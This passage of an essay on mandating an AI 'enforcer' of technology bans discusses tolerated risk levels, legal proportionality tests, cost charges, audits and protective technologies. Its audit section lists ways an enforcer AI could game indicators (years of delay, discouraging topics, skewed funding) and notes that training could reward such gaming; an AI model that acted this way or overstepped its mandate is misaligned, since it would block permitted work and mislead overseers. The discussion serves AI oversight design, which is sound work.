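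Leaving the matter to the balancing stage would not reliably protect synthetic biology. Closing the laboratories costs $299 billion a year more than screening and lowers the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a pandemic would do more than about $1,500 trillion of damage. That is about 1.5 billion deaths if each counts as a loss of $1 million. Covid-19 was far less deadly, but Bostrom's imaginary pathogen, which could kill billions from a single release, would pass the threshold. An enforcer that always assumed the worst pathogen would close the laboratories and could truthfully report that it had weighed the costs.

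### Stating how much risk to tolerate

The last row of the table shows a simpler solution. If the mandate sets a tolerated risk of 0.15 per cent a year, both measures meet it. Screening is less intrusive, so closing the laboratories is unnecessary. The enforcer gets no credit for reducing the risk from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent.

The WTO agreement has a necessity test of this kind. Each country chooses its own "appropriate level" of protection. A measure is too restrictive if another reasonably available measure would achieve that level and restrict trade significantly less.

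In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, applied this test to Australia's ban on imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. The ban reduced the risk of importing fish diseases to zero, but Australia had said that it wanted "very low" risk and was not following a zero-risk approach. The Appellate Body held that an alternative had to meet the level of protection that Australia had stated, because that level was the objective and the measure was only an instrument for achieving it. The panel that first heard the case had thought instead that any alternative must protect Australia as well as its existing measure did. The Appellate Body nevertheless overturned the panel's finding against Australia on this point, because the panel had examined a rule about heat treatment instead of the import ban.

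The Appellate Body added that if a country states no level, or states one too vaguely, a panel may infer it from the measure the country actually applies. This stops governments from avoiding the test by keeping quiet, but the same rule would help an enforcer avoid it. If the mandate did not say how much risk to tolerate, an enforcer that had already closed the laboratories could take their 0.08 per cent as the standard, and screening would fail to meet it.

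Choosing the acceptable level of risk is politically hard. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year sounds small, but it adds up to about 18 per cent over 200 years, and few politicians would want to sign a document that accepts an 18 per cent chance of a plague. If they chose 0.09 per cent instead, only closure would meet it, so the same test would permit closure. Narrow measures may also fail if the list of bans is long, because 20 technologies sharing a total allowance of 0.1 per cent would get only 0.005 per cent each. The WTO does not require countries to state their level as a number, but an AI needs a more definite instruction than "very low", because it would otherwise decide for itself what that meant.

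A mandate could make the choice less stark by requiring the enforcer to keep reducing the risk below the tolerated level, but only through measures that block no additional harmless work. The mandate should also limit the tolerance to projects the enforcer has failed to find. If the enforcer discovers somebody making a plague, it should stop them even if the year's risk is still below the tolerated level.

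### Judges who know less than the enforcer

Courts have occasionally used proportionality to stop governments from going too far, even against nuclear weapons. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five of the UK Supreme Court's nine judges found this arbitrary and disproportionate, because the Treasury had left alone comparable banks that posed the same risk. Six of the nine held that the Treasury should also have heard the bank's objections before it acted. An enforcer could likewise hear a laboratory's objections before acting against it, except in emergencies. The ruling on arbitrariness would be less helpful, because an enforcer could also end the unequal treatment by closing every comparable laboratory.

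Judges are more reluctant to overrule the government when they think it knows better. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) concerned a British businessman whose assets the government had frozen worldwide after Russia invaded Ukraine. The majority gave ministers wide discretion because they were more competent in foreign affairs than the court, and required only that the freeze plausibly contribute to the pressure on Russia. Lord Leggatt dissented, arguing that judges abdicate their responsibility when they defer to the government on whether it has struck a fair balance.

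The UK Supreme Court dealt with the necessity test in a single paragraph of its judgment. British judges use a more flexible version of the test, in which a less intrusive measure counts only if it could be used "without unacceptably compromising" the aim. The court decided that no such measure existed and noted that the businessman's lawyers "could point to none".

An enforcer would know far more about pathogens than any judge, so the test would barely constrain it if judges showed it the same deference. We could hardly expect a biologist to think of a screening method that the AI had missed. The mandate should therefore require the enforcer to look for narrower measures itself and publish what it finds. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (Dekhuijzen and De Hert, 2025) discusses a continuing disagreement among legal scholars over whether necessity requires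 a less intrusive measure or the least intrusive one. Courts can compare only a few options, but an AI could compare thousands, so it is reasonable to hold the AI to the stricter standard of the least intrusive measure.

Another AI could check the results. Neyman suggests dividing the night-watchman into one system that decides on an action, a second that checks that the action is within the night-watchman's powers, and a third that carries it out. This would help most if different teams trained the systems, so that they did not share blind spots.

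### Charging for blocked progress

A rule like the tolerated risk gives a yes or no answer, so it does not encourage the enforcer to make a permitted measure any less burdensome. A price could. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that society should try to minimise the total cost of crime, which includes the cost of catching and punishing offenders as well as the harm they do. It follows that the best amount of crime is usually above zero, because preventing the last few offences costs more than they would. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later helped to develop this into a general theory of law enforcement. For an enforcer of technology bans, the total would be

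*total cost = cost of enforcement + expected harm from failures + value of the harmless work blocked*

An enforcer that ignores the last term will block too much. A charge equal to that term would correct this, and is equivalent to setting w, the weight on other people's losses, to 1. But setting w to 1 did not prevent broad suppression in the earlier example with 100 unreliable watch-points, so a charge works better alongside a tolerated level of risk than in place of one.

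Charging the enforcer for the costs it imposes on others is most useful for improving narrow measures. Suppose laboratories place a million DNA orders a year and each day's wait costs a customer $50. Screening that takes ten days then costs customers $500 million a year, and screening that takes one day costs them $50 million. The enforcer has no reason to hurry unless it is charged for these costs, in which case it would spend up to $450 million a year to screen the orders in a day.

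Polinsky and Shavell's work also suggests a reason for accuracy that doesn't depend on the value of science. People obey a rule partly because obeying makes punishment less likely. If an enforcer closes 60 per cent of the laboratories that break its rules and 40 per cent of those that keep them, obeying lowers a laboratory's risk of closure by only 20 percentage points. Closing laboratories by mistake therefore weakens deterrence, though this matters little for the few people who would release a plague whatever the punishment.

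Someone has to estimate the value of the blocked work. The enforcer would have a reason to underestimate it, and the laboratories to overestimate it. An independent body could make the estimate, or laboratories could declare the value of their work in advance and pay a small levy on that amount, which would discourage exaggeration. Nielsen wonders whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help evaluate the risks of new technologies. They might also help estimate the benefits, but people couldn't bet on a discovery until someone had described it.

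Discoveries that nobody makes are especially hard to price because a few are worth far more than the rest. If 999 projects out of 1,000 are worth $1 million each and one is worth $100 billion, the average is about $101 million. An assessor who looked at a typical project would set the charge at about a hundredth of the right amount. Past profits are also a poor guide, since much of an invention's benefit goes to its users and to later inventors. Taxes on pollution face the same problem, and Nielsen credits the political scientist Elinor Ostrom with stressing how hard it is to tax a harm that can't easily be measured or traced.

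The charge must also affect something the enforcer cares about. Neyman's night-watchman may earn money in the world economy, so it could simply earn more to cover the charge. The designers could put the charge into the enforcer's objective, or give the enforcer a fixed yearly allowance of harmless work that it may block. The enforcer could not buy a larger allowance, but if it used up the allowance by October, it might then have to ignore a real threat.

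### Auditing science and industry

People could also judge the enforcer by results. Auditors might track how many new medicines reach patients, how many students choose biology, how long permits take, and how quickly productivity grows. A sharp worsening in these measures would justify an investigation.

A slow decline would be harder to notice. If economic growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, auditors would need about 16 years of figures to be reasonably sure that average growth had fallen from 2 per cent to 1. By then people would be about 15 per cent poorer than if it had stayed at 2 per cent.

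The auditors would still not know what had caused a slowdown. Nielsen describes a debate about why productivity has grown more slowly since about 1970. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the most important inventions, such as the internal combustion engine and refrigeration, could happen only once. Nielsen suggests that stricter safety rules may also have contributed. Economists have not settled the question after half a century, so an enforcer accused of slowing science could plausibly reply that the easy discoveries had run out.

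An enforcer that wanted good scores could also suppress progress in ways that the indicators miss:

- It could approve nearly every project, but only after two years of questions. The approval rate would look excellent.
- It could let scientists learn that some subjects bring trouble. They would stop proposing work on them, and the enforcer would have nothing to refuse.
- If it influenced funding, it could pay for hundreds of small improvements to existing vaccines and none for new methods. The number of papers might even rise.

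Training that rewards an AI for both low risk and good indicators would favour delay and discouragement, which achieve both fairly easily, even if the AI had no plan to deceive anyone.

Better audits would be harder to satisfy in this way. Auditors could submit harmless test projects without saying who they are and time the response. They could also require the enforcer to exempt a random sample of low-risk projects, then check whether these finish sooner. To find out about discouraged work, they would have to interview people who had left a field or decided not to enter it. The auditors would need their own data and funding, because an enforcer that ran the statistics office would in effect be auditing itself.

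### Defences that shorten the list

People don't have to ban a technology if they can make it harmless. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. His examples of protective technologies include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes. Even if people are bound to develop every possible technology eventually, they are safer if a vaccine comes before the weapon it protects against, or at least soon after.

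Protection against disease can shorten a list of bans. In a simple model of epidemics, an outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. If air filters in buildings cut transmission by 60 per cent, any airborne disease that would otherwise spread to fewer than 2.5 people per case dies out. A vaccine that cuts the remaining transmission by 80 per cent raises the limit to 12.5, which covers nearly every airborne disease except those as contagious as measles. An enforcer would then have much less reason to police work on pathogens below the limit, although some could still kill the people they infect directly.

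Better defences also make imperfect narrow enforcement more acceptable. In the earlier choice between 100 watch-points and three general closures, an enforcer that gave full weight to other people's losses would switch to the watch-points once better defences cut the harm from a failure from 10,000 to below about 1,530. A mandate could therefore require the enforcer to consider better defences, among other alternatives, before it restricts a field.

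Interest in this approach has grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds "societal resilience", society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, as a fourth area of research because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. In computer security, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes differential access, under which AI developers would give defenders more access to powerful AI than others, so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers used them.

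Companies may not supply enough protection on their own. Nielsen points out that markets produce safety well when customers themselves face an obvious danger. For example, after several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. But the benefits of clean air in a pandemic go largely to people who did not pay for the filters, so governments would probably have to fund them.

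Some protective work also makes attacks easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, which can help an attacker as well as the software's owner. It warns that such research may shift the balance between attack and defence unpredictably. An enforcer told to promote protective technologies would need to judge each one, and could make the same mistakes people have made.

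A more serious objection is that some attacks may have no practical defence. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that designing and releasing a biological weapon with AI may be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a population, even if the public institutions doing so have far more computing power than the attacker. Defenders may have to reach billions of people after a single successful release.

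Defences that cannot stop an outbreak can still slow it. Suppose each person infected with a new disease infects three others five days later. In about two months, one infection grows to a million new infections every five days. With filters that cut transmission by 60 per cent, this takes over a year, which may be long enough to produce a vaccine. Slowing the disease is much cheaper than vaccinating everyone in advance against every pathogen that somebody might invent.

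Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against them, and that differential development cannot solve a problem where attack keeps its advantage over defence even when both are fully developed. Such weapons would still require bans and an enforcer that finds individual projects. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly says that preparation for AI models that anyone can download must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern them. But if defences have made bans on most other technologies unnecessary, the enforcer has fewer projects to watch for and can more easily keep risk within a low limit without closing whole fields.
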